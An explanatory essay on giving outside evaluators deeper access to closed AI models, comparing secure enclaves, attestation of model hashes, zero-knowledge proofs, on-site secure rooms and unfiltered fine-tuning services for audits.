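Fine-tuning runs and agent tools often fail at first, and a sealed system makes it harder to find out why. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that breakpoints, traces and similar debugging features don't work inside an enclave. The developer's engineers, who know the model best, may also be unable to see the evaluator's code or data.

PySyft partly deals with this by letting each side supply a mock version of its model or tests for the other to practise on. That should catch ordinary programming errors, such as a file in the wrong format. Mock versions won't show the evaluator that a learning rate is too high for the real model, or that the real model uses a tool incorrectly. Each such failure would take time, and the team that wrongly cleared Oak ran out of time even without an enclave.

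Secrecy can also conflict with preventing misuse. If the developer can't see the prompts, it can't notice someone with a stolen password asking a helpful-only model for attack code. *Auditor in a box* suggests a possible solution, an open-source AI model that runs inside the enclave and carries out only commands that both sides have agreed on. This model could check the prompts for misuse without showing them to the developer. It would still help to limit how long accounts last and what they can do, two of the principles behind the security controls that Hurel and colleagues propose.

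### Which model is running?

An evaluator who can only query a model has to take the developer's word for which model is answering. Attestation can prove that a file of weights with a particular hash produced the results. By itself, it doesn't prove that customers will use the same model, since the developer could load a weaker one for the evaluation.

Schnabl and colleagues close this gap by running the product in an enclave as well. Their system publishes a signed record linking the model's hash, the test's hash and the score. When a customer later uses the product, its enclave checks that the hash of the weights matches the one in the record. Serving customers from enclaves is a much bigger commitment for the developer than using one for a week of testing.

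A helpful-only model is harder to verify because its weights, and therefore its hash, differ from the product's. Schnabl and colleagues' method for compressed models might help. Their enclave compresses the original model and signs a statement that the compressed version came from it. An enclave that trained away a model's refusals could sign a similar statement, but the evaluator would still have to judge whether the training had damaged the model's abilities.

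Without enclaves, a trusted party could rerun some of the prompts on known weights and compare the outputs. Small differences in how chips add numbers can change a model's answer, so exact comparison is difficult. At the May workshop, Roy Rinberg presented a prototype that handles these differences.

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical demonstration that a computation was correct, without revealing its secret inputs. The developer would publish a commitment to its weights, run the model on the evaluator's prompts and attach a proof that the answers came from those weights. Nobody would have to trust a chip manufacturer. Producing such proofs has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the model, but researchers have been narrowing the gap, and real-time proofs for leading models may become possible in the next few years. In the basic version, the developer runs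 the model and therefore sees the evaluator's tests. A proof also makes a reported score more trustworthy without helping the evaluator elicit more from the model.

### Secure rooms

A secure room needs much less new technology. The evaluator visits a locked site, works on machines with no outside connection, and leaves with notes that the developer's staff have checked. Apollo Research's summary of the 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues mentions such a room as a way to prevent theft. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also discusses clean teams, which are small groups allowed to see confidential material that is withheld from their colleagues.

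On site, an evaluator could write a new loss function, run it, see it fail and ask an engineer for help the same afternoon. No other design offers as much freedom, and it suits large models because they can stay on the developer's usual hardware. The main risk of a leak is that a skilled visitor could easily remember the model's width or an unusual training technique, though nobody could memorise a trillion weights. The evaluator's tests are also exposed, since they run on the developer's machines. This exposure matters more for a benchmark the evaluator wants to keep using for years than for a fine-tuning experiment it will run only once.

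### Fine-tuning without an enclave

None of the enclave trials described here included fine-tuning, although it has usually raised scores more than access to activations has. Fine-tuning may also be the easiest kind of deep access to provide, because an evaluator would need only a fine-tuning service like the one OpenAI sold to customers, but without its data filters. The developer would have to guard the fine-tuned copy, since it might help with dangerous tasks, but evaluators would receive only its answers.

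An enclave would also hide the evaluator's demonstrations from the developer, which is useful but not essential for a first test. Access to activations takes more preparation because the developer has to decide which layers to expose and how much data to let out. OpenMined and Pour Demain presented a proposal for a European pilot in November 2026, and *A Blueprint for a Secure EU AI Audit Ecosystem* recommends starting with voluntary pilots and making audits mandatory once the pilots have shown that the approach is feasible. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026) cites only 5–7% extra inference time on a model with 744 billion weights, but that matches the overhead in Tlaie's test for ordinary generation, without reading activations. A pilot that gave evaluators a closed model's activations and a short fine-tuning run would test deep access much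 better than another pilot limited to prompts.
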